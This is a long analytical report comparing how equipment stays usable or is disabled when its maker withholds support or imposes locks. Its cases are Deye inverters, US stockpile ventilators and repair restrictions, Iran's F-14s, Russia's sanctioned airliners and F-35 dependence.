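The only detailed account of a restoration is a reader's comment under the German blog post, and nobody seems to have verified it. The writer, a German with a house in Costa Rica, says that a European version of the inverter locked there and that Deye took 16 days to supply a code, during which the house had no electricity, running water, working toilet or hot meals. A Deye employee explained the delay by saying "I'm on a business trip". After unlocking the inverter, the owner found different firmware on it and needed Deye's help again.

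If the comment is accurate, the repair was trivial, but the house lost more than two weeks of power because only Deye had the code and nobody at the company treated the matter as urgent.

### What officials concluded

No official body seems to have published a finding about the Deye shutdown. Governments have instead acted on the general risk. Lithuania had already passed a law against remote Chinese access to larger installations. In July 2026 the US communications regulator, the FCC (2026), put foreign-made inverters on its list of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. The security assessment behind the decision warned that weaknesses in the inverters' remote connections "could enable foreign firms to turn off the inverters". The FCC's notice does not mention Deye, but Electrek connects the ban to the Reuters report, which led senators to open an inquiry into "kill switches".

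The ban does not protect households that already have such an inverter, because it does not apply to installed equipment or previously authorised models (Martin, 2026, *Foreign Inverter Ban*).

The Deye episode only weakly supports the fear that a hostile government could black out a country through its solar inverters. Experts told Reuters that control of 3 to 4 gigawatts could cause widespread disruption in Europe, while one quoted by DW in 2026 put the threshold at about 10 gigawatts. Even 3 gigawatts would take half a million home inverters at 6 kilowatts each, the largest size in Deye's new series. DW knew of no case in which anyone had used Chinese inverters to shut down part of a European grid. The 2024 lock was commercial and small in scale, but it makes the fear more credible technically, because households on another continent lost their power through a decision by the manufacturer.

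### When disconnecting helps

Keeping equipment off the internet, often proposed as a defense against remote disablement, would have saved a Deye inverter in November 2024. But a Porsche's anti-theft unit guards against a condition close to being offline, and most reports say a lost connection caused the cars to lock.

| What happens | Porsche with a tracking unit | Deye inverter in a barred country |
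|---|---|---|
| The outside signal fails | The engine may lock | It keeps running |
| The holder keeps it offline from the start | Safe only if someone has also disabled the unit | It kept running in November 2024 |
| The holder disconnects it after it has locked | Disabling the unit often restored the car | No report that this helped; a code from Deye reportedly did |
| The holder takes it to another country | No reported effect | It may lock once it goes online |

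Blocking the signals to the car's tracking unit can lock the engine, but disabling the unit itself can unlock it. A holder who does not know how a machine will respond to each step could make it unusable while trying to protect it.

Keeping an inverter offline can also be difficult. In a later case in Germany, Deye sent an automatic update to small inverters used with balcony solar panels, and some of them stopped producing electricity. heise online's *Balcony power plants* reports that the update arrived even where owners had blocked a particular internet address to keep Deye out. Most of the affected owners had apparently not connected a safety relay that Deye had supplied to meet a German standard, so Deye had a stronger safety justification than in the earlier case.

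A hidden radio would defeat the precaution. Reuters' sources said that US experts had found undocumented communication devices, including cellular radios, in some Chinese inverters and batteries. The sources did not name the manufacturers or say how many devices the experts had found. The security expert Bruce Schneier called the report "short on fact and long on innuendo" in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters* (Schneier on Security, 2025). The Department of Energy said that such functions might not be malicious.

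Owners also have more trouble getting an offline inverter repaired. When owners of balcony inverters in Germany needed help, Deye asked them to put the devices online for remote diagnosis. A household that had kept its inverter offline for years might have to connect it because of an ordinary fault, exposing it to a location check for the first time.

Location checks are a problem for emergency equipment because people move it to wherever the emergency is. A commenter quoted by the German blog pointed out that Deye's notice barred using an inverter in a country as well as selling it there, so it could also affect second-hand buyers and legal re-imports. A relief agency that bought inverters in one country and sent them to another after an earthquake would face the same risk. The inverters could pass a test at the warehouse, then lock when someone at the destination connected them to the internet.

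## Ventilators in the US national stockpile and in hospital storerooms

Ventilators push air and oxygen into the lungs of patients who cannot breathe unaided. Some of those in the US government's emergency reserve did not work when hospitals needed them in the spring of 2020, mostly because maintenance had lapsed. Nobody had locked them. Meanwhile, hospital technicians had other ventilators that they could not put back into use because the manufacturer withheld the necessary software or passwords.

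### What the stockpile held

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) runs the Strategic National Stockpile, a store of medicines and medical equipment that supplements state and local supplies in an emergency. Congress first funded it in 1998 to prepare for biological and chemical attacks, and later widened its role to include pandemics and natural disasters, according to *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned to Respond Effectively* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2023). The budget did not keep up with the wider role, so managers prioritized products they could not buy quickly on the open market.

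Ventilators are sold on the open market, but the national stockpile still increased its supply from about 4,000 around 2008 to 16,600 in March 2020, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *The Government's Secret Ventilator Stockpile Is Nowhere Near Enough* (2020). US hospitals had about 160,000 of their own, many already in use. One study had estimated that as many as 742,000 patients could need a ventilator in a severe pandemic.

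The stockpile held three models: the Impact Uni-Vent 754, the Puritan Bennett LP10 and the LTV 1200. Puritan Bennett gave notice in August 2006 that it would stop making the LP10 that November (Dworetzky, 2020, *Federal ventilator stockpile has only 16,600 units, says CPI report*). The LP10 must therefore be the unnamed model that, according to the Center for Public Integrity, its manufacturer stopped servicing in 2011. In 2014 the government paid Philips to develop a new ventilator for the stockpile, but none had arrived by the time of the pandemic.

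*Experimental studies on performance of ventilators stored in the Strategic National Stockpile* (2018) describes government tests of 36 ventilators, 12 of each model. They worked reliably after long storage with regular maintenance, except that seven of the 12 Uni-Vents (58%) had batteries that ran for less time than the manufacturer specified. A ventilator with a weak battery can still run from a wall socket, but it is poorly suited to use in an ambulance or during a power outage.

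### The maintenance contract that lapsed

*A Ventilator Stockpile, With One Hitch* (The New York Times, 1 April 2020) reported that 2,109 of the stockpile's ventilators were unavailable. Vyaire Medical, which makes the LTV 1200, had maintained some of the stock until its contract ran out in late August 2019. The government awarded a broader contract to Agiliti, a maintenance company in Minneapolis, and Vyaire protested. Agiliti was ordered to stop work before it had started and did not get the $38 million job until late January 2020. By then, maintenance had been stopped for about five months. Agiliti's chief executive said he did not know "if anybody was responsible" for the machines during the gap, and HHS did not answer the newspaper's questions about it.

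HHS gave a milder explanation in June, when a spokesperson told FactCheck.org for *Trump Inherited More Ventilators Than Have Been Distributed* (2020) that 16,660 ventilators had been "serviced, recertified and operable" in March and another 2,425 had been in routine maintenance. The two counts are compatible. By 1 April the government had shipped about 7,000 machines and still had about 9,400, for a total close to 16,660. Agiliti could also have finished about 300 of the 2,425 by then. The accounts differ on why the rest were out of service.

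Both explanations may be partly right. Each ventilator in the stockpile is now serviced every year, although the manufacturers recommend servicing only every two years, according to *SNS-held Ventilator Maintenance*, a page from ASPR, the HHS office in charge. If the schedule was the same in 2019, some machines would always have been out for servicing, and a machine five months overdue would still have been within the manufacturer's interval. But a five-month halt across the whole stock would have made about 8,000 machines overdue by the stockpile's own standard. Either the halt affected only part of the stock or the 16,660 "ready" machines included some that were due for servicing.

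The lapse therefore seems to have left a backlog of machines needing maintenance rather than 2,000 broken ones. A Vyaire vice president who was taking calls from hospitals said the units reaching them were not "fundamentally broken" but had probably not been maintained.

Agiliti aimed to finish the 2,109 ventilators by 30 April, about three months after it started. HHS told CNN, in a report carried by KVIA, that it was committed to this date, but there seems to be no published confirmation that Agiliti met it.

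The stockpile still had 6,724 ventilators in mid-April despite the delay, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats. By 17 June HHS had sent out 10,640 and said it had met every request. That claim is hard to reconcile with the New York Times' report that Illinois had received 450 of the 4,000 ventilators it requested and New Jersey 300 of 2,300. The government was holding machines back until it knew where the outbreak would be worst. With 2,109 more in working order, it could have released more machines sooner.

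HHS then awarded ten contracts for about 198,000 more ventilators, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *HHS Did Not Fully Comply With Federal Requirements*. The contracts were worth nearly $2.9 billion, about 75 times the value of Agiliti's maintenance contract. The Center for Health Security (2022) put the replenished stock at about 120,000 ventilators, all of which need regular servicing. Vyaire disputed the next maintenance contract too, in 2021 and 2022, and lost in March 2023, according to *Vyaire Medical, Inc* (2023), a ruling by GAO, the federal audit office. There is no sign that maintenance stopped again.

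### How Bloom Energy repaired 170 ventilators in a weekend

In late March 2020, Los Angeles County received 170 nonworking ventilators from the stockpile. HHS had presumably counted them as operable. HHS said the problems with some of the ventilators it had shipped were limited to external batteries.

California sent the 170 machines by truck to Bloom Energy, a fuel-cell manufacturer in Sunnyvale, south of San Francisco. They arrived on the morning of Saturday 28 March, according to Time, and Bloom Energy returned them to Los Angeles on Monday 30 March. Biomedical engineers from Stanford Health Care helped the company test its refurbished machines.

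Bloom had a head start because it was already refurbishing ventilators for the state. It had finished 80 the day before and expected to finish another 120 that Saturday, according to Office of the Governor of California's *In Sunnyvale, Governor Newsom and Mayor Liccardo Tour Bloom Energy* (2020). California had neglected its reserve for longer than the federal government had. KTVU's *Gov. Newsom, Mayor Liccardo tour Sunnyvale company refurbishing ventilators* (2020) reports that 514 of the state's machines had been in boxes since 2011 and had dead batteries.

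A Bloom engineer downloaded the service manual and taught himself in a day to take the ventilators apart and rebuild them, according to BBC's *Coronavirus*. Nobody seems to have published a list of the faults, and if most were dead batteries, the work was fairly easy. But it was quick only because the manual was available and the machines ran once repaired. None of the accounts mentions a password or a software step.

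Similarly, three technicians at Geisinger, a hospital group in Pennsylvania, already had the right training and returned 50 stored ventilators to service over a weekend (Proctor and O'Reilly, 2020, *Hospital Repair Restrictions*).

### Why two broken ventilators did not make one that worked

Medtronic's Puritan Bennett 840 had been in use in hospitals for about 20 years when the pandemic began. It has a unit that delivers the breaths and a separate monitor. If one machine has a broken monitor and another has a broken breathing unit, a technician can combine the working parts, but the combined machine will not run until someone synchronises their software, according to Vice's *Why Repair Techs Are Hacking Ventilators With DIY Dongles From Poland*. Medtronic makes a tool for this but supplies it only to people it has authorised.

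This is parts pairing, and it has the same effect as the component serial number check in some Newag trains, except that repairers knew about the step. A refurbisher whom Vice calls William got around it with a copy of Medtronic's software and an unofficial copy of the adapter, which a hacker in Poland had built into an old clock case. William had repaired at least 70 ventilators that he found on eBay and similar sites and sold them to hospitals and governments across the United States. The hacker said technicians take a manufacturer's course, receive the software and then pass it around.

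Other manufacturers have similar requirements. Hannes Rudolph, who was refurbishing ventilators for hospitals in New York and New Jersey, told Proctor and O'Reilly that he lacked the software tool he needed to complete repairs on Dräger's Evita machines. Bill Bassuk, the head of a Texas college that trains equipment technicians, told Fortune (2020) that without the software "all you have is a bunch of metal".

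A copied tool is less useful on newer ventilators, which contact the manufacturer's server to check that the technician has permission. The Polish hacker said a year's access costs $10,000 to $15,000. A hospital with one of these machines may need a working server and a paid subscription to complete a repair, even if the fault was mechanical.

### The safety argument for repair locks

A badly calibrated ventilator can injure or kill a patient, so manufacturers have a serious reason to care who repairs it. Medtronic told Vice that machines like the 840 contain more than 1,500 components and complex software, and that tools and manuals are not enough without continual training. Manufacturers also say they would be liable if someone else's repair hurt a patient. They argue that medical devices are "categorically different" from consumer electronics, according to RAPS's *FTC to focus enforcement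 action on illegal repair*.

The synchronisation may also have a good technical reason. A monitor running different software from the breathing unit might display the wrong settings or miss an alarm. That would justify requiring the step, but it would not explain why a hospital's own qualified technician cannot perform it.

Repairers' main complaint is delay. Bassuk told Vice that one manufacturer was two to three weeks behind on ventilator repairs even before the pandemic. A manager of technicians at 14 hospitals said that a colleague's certification lapsed during the crisis, and that the manufacturer at first refused to provide the information he needed to service a ventilator he had worked on for 12 years. Training can also be expensive. One technician told Proctor and O'Reilly that a maintenance course cost $28,000 for a device worth about $35,000.

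Manufacturers can relax these rules quickly. GE normally requires a four-day in-person course before it releases service information for its ventilators, but it waived the requirement during the pandemic after public pressure.

The available evidence on safety mostly favours the repairers. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, found that independent companies as well as manufacturers provide "high quality, safe, and effective servicing". It drew on a study by ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, of 2.1 million reports of device failures over ten years. ECRI could attribute only about 100 of these reports (0.005%) to servicing or maintenance. The true number may be higher, because a hospital may not realise that an earlier repair caused a failure. According to testimony by J. Scot Mackeil (2026), a hospital technician who supports repair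 rights, trade associations dismiss the FDA's findings.

The FDA assessed independent servicing in general, so its conclusion is weak evidence about a ventilator assembled from second-hand halves with copied software. William's 70 machines may have worked perfectly, but nobody seems to have tracked how they performed.

The manager of the 14 hospitals' technicians said that the hospital carries the liability risk and reported never having heard of a manufacturer being named in a lawsuit. This is one person's experience, but hospitals have their own reasons to avoid dangerous repairs.

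A better safeguard is to test every machine before it reaches a patient, as ECRI's *Ventilators Obtained from Storage, Unknown Sources, or Accelerated Manufacturing Require Inspection* (2020) recommends for all incoming ventilators. Some from the national stockpile were not fully functional when inspected, and up to 30% of new ones straight from manufacturers also failed, mainly because of missing parts and damage in transit. ECRI also advised hospitals to look for manuals on public websites, including Frank's Hospital Workshop, run by a technician in Tanzania. Proctor and O'Reilly report that manufacturers had demanded that the site remove ventilator manuals.

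### How many machines repair restrictions kept out of use

The best-known figures come from Proctor and O'Reilly's 2020 survey of 222 medical repair professionals. Of those who worked with ventilators, 29.2% (roughly 45 people) had some that they could not use because they lacked parts and service information. Another finding is more worrying for a reserve: 51.9% had working ventilators that they could not have repaired on site if they had broken. Those machines would have passed an inspection.

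The survey does not show how many ventilators were out of use, since a respondent could have had one or fifty. The question also did not distinguish software locks from missing parts or manuals. The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, which published the survey, campaigns for repair rights, and technicians with a grievance were probably more likely to respond. Still, ECRI, which was not campaigning, heard from hospitals that could not get timely service or repair parts from ventilator manufacturers.

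PIRG repeated the survey for a report in March 2026, and the answers were worse:

| How often manufacturers denied technicians service information for critical equipment | 2020 survey | 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the time | 17% | 31% |
| Somewhat frequently | 48% | 48% |
| Never | 4% | 0% |

TechNation, a trade magazine, published the comparison, which covers 219 answers from 2020 and 107 from 2026. The increase is probably too large to be chance if the two groups were similar, but nobody has shown that they were. Software was the most common barrier in the 2026 survey, according to 24x7, another trade magazine. Seventy percent of respondents said restrictions on diagnostic tools commonly delayed patient care.

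Hospitals can also lose repair access they had when they bought a machine. 404 Media's *Medical Device Company Tells Hospitals They're No Longer Allowed to Fix Machine* describes a manufacturer that changed its policy and withdrew hospitals' permission to repair equipment costing more than $100,000.

Legislation has mostly not addressed the problem. All 50 US states have now considered right-to-repair bills, according to Carey's *All 50 U.S. states address right to repair restrictions*, but lawmakers have often left out medical equipment, as Oregon did in its law on parts pairing. In February 2026, Gay Gordon-Byrne (2026), who leads a coalition of repairers, testified to Vermont legislators on a repair bill and objected to parts pairing in medical equipment.

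### If the stockpile's ventilators had needed the manufacturer's approval

Neglect made the stockpile's machines unusable, and software made some of the ventilators in hospitals harder to repair. There is no evidence that a software lock disabled any of the stockpile's machines or slowed Agiliti's work on them. If both problems had affected the same machines, the result would have been much worse than either problem alone, because neglect causes many small faults at once and parts pairing limits how many people can repair them.

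At Bloom's pace of 80 to 120 machines a day, 2,109 ventilators would take about three to four weeks. The manager of the 14 hospitals' technicians said that some manufacturers have only three technicians for the entire country. If only those three could perform the last step, and each worked on nothing else and finished ten machines a day, the job would take ten weeks. Software that accepted only approved replacement batteries would be a particular problem, because almost every stored machine eventually needs a new battery.

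A software lock would also have given Vyaire power over Agiliti, its competitor for the maintenance contract. Vyaire made the LTV 1200, one of the stockpiled models, and was disputing the loss of the contract. If the LTV 1200 had needed Vyaire's approval after each repair, Agiliti could have won the contract and still been unable to finish the work, much like SPS with the Polish trains. Vyaire might well have cooperated, since it was sending supplies to hospitals overnight that spring, but HHS would have had to rely on its cooperation.

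Technicians might have had nobody to ask for help with the LP10, because its manufacturer had stopped servicing it nine years earlier. If they ran short of parts, they would have had to take them from other LP10s. Parts pairing would have blocked that unless somebody had kept the manufacturer's tool or made an unofficial copy.

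## Aircraft that kept flying after their makers withdrew support

Iran kept American fighter jets flying for more than four decades after the United States stopped supporting them, partly by taking parts from some jets to repair others. Russian airlines still fly most of their Boeings and Airbuses almost five years after those companies cut them off. Both fleets are strong evidence that equipment can stay useful long after its maker withdraws support. They are weaker evidence about the F-35, a newer American fighter, because it needs a supply of data as well as parts and no country has yet had to operate one without American help.

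### Iran's F-14s

The F-14 Tomcat, a two-seat fighter with a long-range radar, entered service with the US Navy in the 1970s. Iran, then ruled by the Shah, ordered 80. The usual explanation, according to 19FortyFive, is that it wanted to intercept fast, high-flying Soviet reconnaissance aircraft. NewsX's *How Much Does F-14 Jets Cost?* (2026) reports that the deal cost about $2 billion and covered hundreds of Phoenix long-range missiles, pilot training and long-term support. Iran had received 79 jets when the 1979 revolution ended the deal. It asked for the last one in 2010, without success.

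After the revolution, Iran lost its American contractors and its normal supply of parts. StrategyPage's *Warplanes* (2015) repeats a rumour that American technicians had also sabotaged the jets and their weapons. If they did, it had little effect, because F-14s fought in the war with Iraq from 1980 to 1988. According to The Space Review, Iran claims that its F-14s destroyed at least 160 Iraqi aircraft, 55 of them confirmed, and that it lost 16 F-14s, seven of them in accidents. Iraq's claims differ, but the jets were clearly flying. US estimates usually put the number in working order at 15 to 20, and sometimes below ten, yet on 11 February 1985 Iran flew 25 over Tehran. The estimates could still be right, since a jet that can manage a flypast may not be fit for combat.

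Iran kept its F-14s flying by stripping some jets for parts, making other parts itself and buying more on the black market, as Task & Purpose describes. One F-14 returned to service after 14 years on the ground, according to StrategyPage. None of these accounts mentions parts pairing.

After the US Navy retired its own F-14s in 2006, the Pentagon destroyed the leftover spare parts to keep them from being smuggled to Iran. The National Interest's *What Do Iran and Top Gun Have in Common?* adds that in 2007 a Long Island man was under arrest for exporting F-14 and F-5 parts to Malaysia, on their way to Tehran.

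Iran has not published the number of F-14s in service, as RFE/RL's *Iran's Aging Fleet Of U.S.-Made Fighter Planes* notes beside photographs of an overhaul. Outside estimates come from StrategyPage, The National Interest, the military site Trench Art and Asianet Newsable:

| Date of estimate | F-14s left | Usable | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | About 30 | At least 12 able to fly | StrategyPage |
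| Undated, probably around 2020 | 40 to 43 | 20 fully mission capable | The National Interest |
| June 2025 | About 48 | About 12 usually active | Trench Art |
| Undated, probably mid-2020s | 20 to 25 | Fewer than 12 fully operational | Asianet Newsable |

The four estimates of how many jets survived differ by more than a factor of two, probably because only some count derelicts. The estimates of how many worked are closer, with three of the four at about a dozen, or 15% of the jets delivered. That is a poor result for an air force, but the stock was far from useless.

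StrategyPage's *Attrition* (2018) is harsher, calling the Iranian air force "largely a fraud" because most of its aircraft cannot fly and the rest would be easy targets. This is probably a fair judgment of its ability to fight. The F-14's missiles were running out, its electronics were old, and in June 2025 Israel bombed at least two of the jets on the ground in Tehran. According to NDTV's *Tomcats Down?*, Israel then attacked the F-14 facilities at Isfahan in March 2026 without saying how many jets it had destroyed, and it is unclear how many can still fly. If none can, Israeli bombing may have grounded the fleet before the shortage of parts did.

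### Russia's Boeings and Airbuses

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Western sanctions ended sales of aircraft and parts to Russian airlines. About 75% of the country's commercial fleet came from the United States, the EU or Canada, according to RFE/RL's *Russia Dusts Off Ukrainian-Designed, Soviet-Era Passenger Jets As Sanctions Bite* (2026). Boeing and Airbus also stopped providing technical support, which normally includes revisions to manuals and software. Bermuda, where leasing companies had registered many of the aircraft, suspended their certificates of airworthiness in March 2022.

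The loss of certificates mattered less than it might have, because an airliner's systems do not check for one. Russia moved the foreign-registered aircraft to its own register practically overnight, and Russian authorities could then declare them fit to fly. Verkkouutiset's *Viranomaiset myöntävät* (2026) describes the re-registration as theft by administrative procedure. An airliner's navigation database is due for replacement every 28 days, but an old one does not lock the aircraft or stop its engines. It is a safety problem, because it leaves the pilots with outdated information about routes and airports.

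In June 2026 the newspaper Kommersant counted 130 of 673 aircraft, or 19%, out of service at Russia's 11 largest airlines, according to Info.sk's *Rusko*. These airlines carry more than 90% of passengers. The 543 available aircraft included some Russian-built ones. About 10% of the fleet is normally grounded for summer repairs, as Infostart's *Nagy a baj Oroszországban, tíz repülőből kettő működésképtelen* (2026) notes, so sanctions and other problems had grounded roughly 60 more than usual.

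Some airlines kept much more of their fleets flying than others. The state-controlled Aeroflot Group had 37 of its 349 aircraft out of service, which is about normal. At the other large airlines, the share was nearly 30%, according to The Moscow Times' *Fleet Groundings Mount at Several Russian Airlines as Sanctions Strain Maintenance* (2026). Azur Air could fly only six of its 23 aircraft.

Newer aircraft seem to have been affected most. S7, Russia's largest private airline, had grounded 33 of its 104 aircraft, all but one of them A320neos, an Airbus model with a newer type of engine. Ural Airlines had grounded all its A321neos, the longer version. Engine defects have grounded many of these models outside Russia too, but airlines elsewhere can send the engines to the manufacturer's workshops. Meanwhile, Russian airlines are preparing old Boeing 747s to return to service, because Boeing built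 more than 1,500 of them and parts are plentiful.

Russia buys parts through a network of intermediary companies. In February 2025 the US Department of Justice announced the arrest of three people linked to an Ohio company, on charges of exporting $2 million worth of aircraft parts to Russia. Aeroflot has sent Airbus aircraft to Tehran for maintenance, where Iranian engineers have had decades of practice. Ural plans to dismantle, repair and reassemble its A320s without Airbus's certification, so that they can fly for more than 96,000 hours.

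These methods make flying less safe. Verkkouutiset reports that more than 480 aircraft, about half the passenger fleet, were banned from flying at some point between 2023 and 2025 for safety violations. Inspectors found forged maintenance records and repairs by unauthorised organisations, and the head of the transport regulator called the problem systemic. Incident counts also rose, and one estimate projected up to four times as many accidents in 2025 as in 2024, but these counts are harder to interpret because they depend partly on how closely journalists are watching.

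The fleet is also shrinking, and Russia has delivered only 13 of the 127 new airliners it planned for 2023 to 2025. In 2026 it is returning 12 mothballed aircraft to service, including an Antonov An-148, a type that Russian airlines stopped flying after a crash killed 71 people in 2018. Euronews' *Russia asks Vietnam for planes as seized Western fleet falls apart* (2026) reports that Moscow proposed leasing Vietnamese airliners together with their crews. Large long-haul aircraft are going out of use faster than the government expected. Fewer than 60 of Russia's 93 Boeing and Airbus widebodies were in use in February 2026, close to the 52 that the transport ministry had forecast for 2030.

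Russian experts quoted by Info.sk consider having a fifth of the fleet grounded a fairly good result after this long under sanctions, but they expect retirements to accelerate from 2027. Aeroflot intends to keep its smaller Boeings and Airbuses until 2030 to 2035, according to ch-aviation's *Aeroflot to retain Boeing, Airbus narrowbodies until 2030-35*. Dagens' *Russia's Passenger Aircraft Fleet Faces Severe Shortages* reports a forecast that Russia will lose 109 foreign aircraft and 230 domestic ones by 2030. Based on the article's fleet figures, that would be about 14% of the Western aircraft and 60% of the others. If the forecast is even roughly right, aging aircraft and a weak domestic industry threaten Russian aviation at least as much as the withdrawal of Western support.

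### What an F-35 needs from outside

The F-35 is a stealth fighter made by Lockheed Martin, with 19 foreign partners or customers. Unlike a Starlink terminal, it does not need a network's permission to operate, so it would still take off the day after support was cut off. But it depends on a steady supply of data, repairs and parts, most of which the United States controls.

Before a flight, ground crew load a mission data file onto an F-35. The file describes the enemy's air defences, including models of its radar signals. The jet's computers use the file to identify threats and plot a "blue line", the route where the enemy is least likely to detect the aircraft. A US Air Force unit prepares and tests these files for 11 countries, according to TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*. The countries pay the full cost, but US policy bars them from running independent tests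 outside the United States. Britain asked for its own laboratory, and the US finally refused in 2009.

The files travel through a cloud-based logistics network called ALIS, which is gradually being replaced by a newer system, ODIN (Operational Data Integrated Network). The network also handles software updates, maintenance data and orders for parts. After a mission, the crew use it to download the jet's sensor recordings, which analysts can use to update the descriptions of enemy radars. A country cut off from the network would therefore stop receiving new files and lose an important means of improving them.

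Repairs are restricted too. Many of the electronic units are sealed because of export controls, and operators have to send them to designated facilities because nobody in their own country knows how to fix them.

Spare parts for the F-35 come largely from a shared pool that Lockheed Martin manages. The United States and seven other countries use it, including Australia, Britain and the Netherlands, according to The Straits Times' *Missing F-35 fighter parts ‘not sensitive’, says Australia minister*. Australia has a regional parts warehouse near Newcastle, but its defence officials say they do not control exports from it. Under the programme's agreement, a partner needs written American consent to pass parts to another country, while the US only has to consult its partners, according to Parker's *How Australia supplies weapons to Israel*. In an emergency, Australia could presumably seize the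 parts in the warehouse, but it would get only what was in stock at the time.

Even the Pentagon has trouble finding parts in this system. Up in the Sky's *Amerika is duizenden onderdelen voor F-35-straaljagers ‘kwijt’* (2026) reports that US auditors again found thousands of F-35 parts missing from the records. The parts move among nearly 700 storage sites without a reliable central inventory.

### The supposed kill switch

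In early March 2025, President Trump paused military aid to Ukraine, and European newspapers began asking whether the US could remotely disable exported F-35s. Lockheed Martin's *There Is No Kill Switch Pentagon Denies F35 Rumours* traces the idea to social media. The idea spread further after a spokesman for Hensoldt, a company that works with Lockheed Martin, commented in the German newspaper Bild. A Dutch member of parliament cited the spokesman's comments in Nordkamp and Tuinman (2025), *Vragen van het lid Nordkamp (GroenLinks-PvdA) aan de Minister van Defensie*.

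Officials quickly denied that the F-35 could be disabled remotely. Belgium's chief of defence said he had no indication that this was possible, and the Swiss defence department said nobody could block the jets by interfering with their electronics from outside. On 18 March the US office that runs the F-35 programme said, "There is no kill switch." The Dutch government told parliament that it had full operational sovereignty over its F-35s and that only a block on spare parts would affect their use. It also said the US had never used software locks or location limits on them, according to Up in the Sky's *Topmilitair* (2026).

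All of these parties had a reason to defend the F-35, because the programme office and Lockheed Martin want to sell it and the governments had already chosen it. But outside experts agree with them. Stacie Pettyjohn, an analyst at a Washington think tank, told Breaking Defense for *No, there's no 'kill switch'* (2025) that the US could not take control of an F-35 remotely. TWZ, which is otherwise very critical of the dependence, also found no evidence of a kill switch.

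The denials are probably true, but they are hard to check. Outsiders could read the code of the Polish trains, but a private researcher cannot buy an F-35, as the security specialist Ken Munro points out in Thubron (2026), *Dutch defense chief claims F-35 could be "jailbroken like an iPhone"*. The aircraft's flaws are therefore unlikely to become public, and a hidden lock would be just as hard for outsiders to find.

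### How a fleet could fade without a switch

Pettyjohn's main point was that the US would not need a switch. She said the jets would "quickly be hobbled" if it stopped providing maintenance, parts and access to its networks. They could still fly, but enemy air defences would be much more likely to shoot them down.

An air force cut off from support would lose capability in stages. At first it would have its jets, its last mission data files and whatever spares were on its bases. The files would become less reliable as the enemy moved its radars or changed their signals. Sealed electronic units would fail and nobody nearby could repair them, so mechanics would start stripping some jets for parts to keep others flying. Maintaining the stealth coating would also require special facilities. After some months the air force might have fewer flyable jets, each easier to detect and with less reliable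 mission data than before.

Nobody seems to have published a tested estimate of how many months this would take. Even with full support, the US military has historically had low availability rates for its F-35s, partly because of parts shortages, so availability would not be high to begin with. Smuggling parts would be much harder than for airliners, because few countries use them and the US controls them tightly. In 2026, a shipment of parts that included a canopy left Australia for the United States and ended up in Hong Kong, but a single shipment like that would not keep a fleet flying.

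No real case settles whether the F-35 could keep flying without its maker's support. The US expelled Turkey from the programme in 2019 for buying Russian air defence missiles, but Turkey had not yet taken delivery of the jets it had paid for. Israel is the only country with a deal to install its own software, operate outside the ALIS and ODIN logistics systems, and carry out major maintenance independently. Its experience suggests that much of the dependence comes from the terms of sale rather than the engineering, though Israel still needs parts from abroad.

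In February 2026 the Dutch state secretary for defence, Gijs Tuinman, suggested that operators could bypass the maker's restrictions on the F-35's software. "You can jailbreak an F-35 just like an iPhone," he said on a podcast, according to a machine translation in Trevithick (2026), *F-35 Software Could Be Jailbreaked Like An iPhone*. He gave no details, and there is no sign that anyone has tried it. The head of the Dutch armed forces, Onno Eichelsheim, said that the idea did not seem at all sensible and that the Netherlands would not start on it for now. After Tuinman left office, the Dutch government told parliament that his remark should be seen in the wider context of the interview.

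Trevithick thinks jailbreaking an F-35 may be technically feasible but would not replace the US supply of parts and mission data. It could also provoke the US into cutting off both. Unlike the locked Polish trains, an F-35 without support would have shortages that no software change could fix.

Tuinman made a better argument in the same interview, that even without updates the F-35 is still a better aircraft than other fighters. That may well be true at first, and for longer against an enemy whose radars change slowly. He also said that the dependence is mutual because the US needs European components. This makes a cutoff less likely but would not help much once one had begun.

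Justin Bronk, an air power researcher at the British think tank RUSI, accepts that F-35 operators depend on the US but thinks people focus too much on the jet. If a country also relies on the US for targeting, long-range communications and munitions, he argues, the F-35's data files are not its main problem. For many European air forces, replacing the F-35 alone would therefore leave most of that dependence in place.

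### Why the older aircraft lasted

The older aircraft lasted because they mostly needed physical parts from outside, and mainly when something wore out. Iran and Russia could strip parts from other aircraft, copy them or smuggle them in, and they could decide which aircraft to fly and how much risk to accept. The Russian figures support this to some extent, since airlines are bringing 747s back while the newest Airbuses are grounded for lack of engine repairs. Age alone did not protect an aircraft, however. Iran's F-5 fighters are about as old as its F-14s, and StrategyPage describes the F-5s still flying as prone to crashes.

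An F-35 operator with enough jets could manage a parts shortage in the same way for a while, by stripping some of them for spares. It could also store spare engines and sealed electronics if the programme allowed it to own them. But it could not store next year's data on enemy radars, because that data does not exist yet.

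## What decided whether the equipment stayed usable

Iran could repair an F-14 with parts from another, but a Russian unit could not make a working Starlink dish from two disconnected ones. The episodes also differ in how many machines stopped, how long they stayed unusable and who restored them. The table omits the F-35 because no country has yet had to fly one without American support.

| Equipment held | Who could deny use | Trigger | Units stopped | For how long | Who restored them | Evidence |
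|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Deere machines looted from Melitopol | Deere or its dealer | Remote command, reportedly | Perhaps only two of 27 | Some weeks at least | Nobody, as far as reports go | Weak: one unnamed contact and a supplier's comment |
| Newag trains in Poland | Newag, which denies adding locks | Idle days, place, date or a changed part | Six of one railway's 11 at the same time, others elsewhere | Weeks to about four months | Three hired researchers; Newag in some cases | Strong on the code, disputed on who wrote it |
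| Russian forces' Starlink terminals | SpaceX, at Ukraine's request | Terminal not on the approved list | Probably thousands | Months, for most | Front people who registered some terminals | Strong that it happened, weak on the number |
| Ukraine's Starshield terminals | SpaceX and the US government | Speed above a limit | No count; stationary terminals mostly kept working | Ten days, then again from November 2026 | Whoever had set the limit | Good on the effect, disputed on who ordered it |
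| Porsche cars in Russia | Probably nobody on purpose | Probably jamming or spoofing | "Hundreds" | Hours to days | Owners and independent workshops | Good that cars stopped; the cause is an inference |
| Deye inverters | Deye | Failed location check | "A few", according to Deye | 16 days in the one detailed account | Deye, with a code | Thin, and mostly from interested parties |
| Ventilators in the US stockpile | Nobody | Lapsed maintenance | 2,425 of about 19,000 | Up to several months | Agiliti and Bloom Energy | Good on the number, disputed on the reason |
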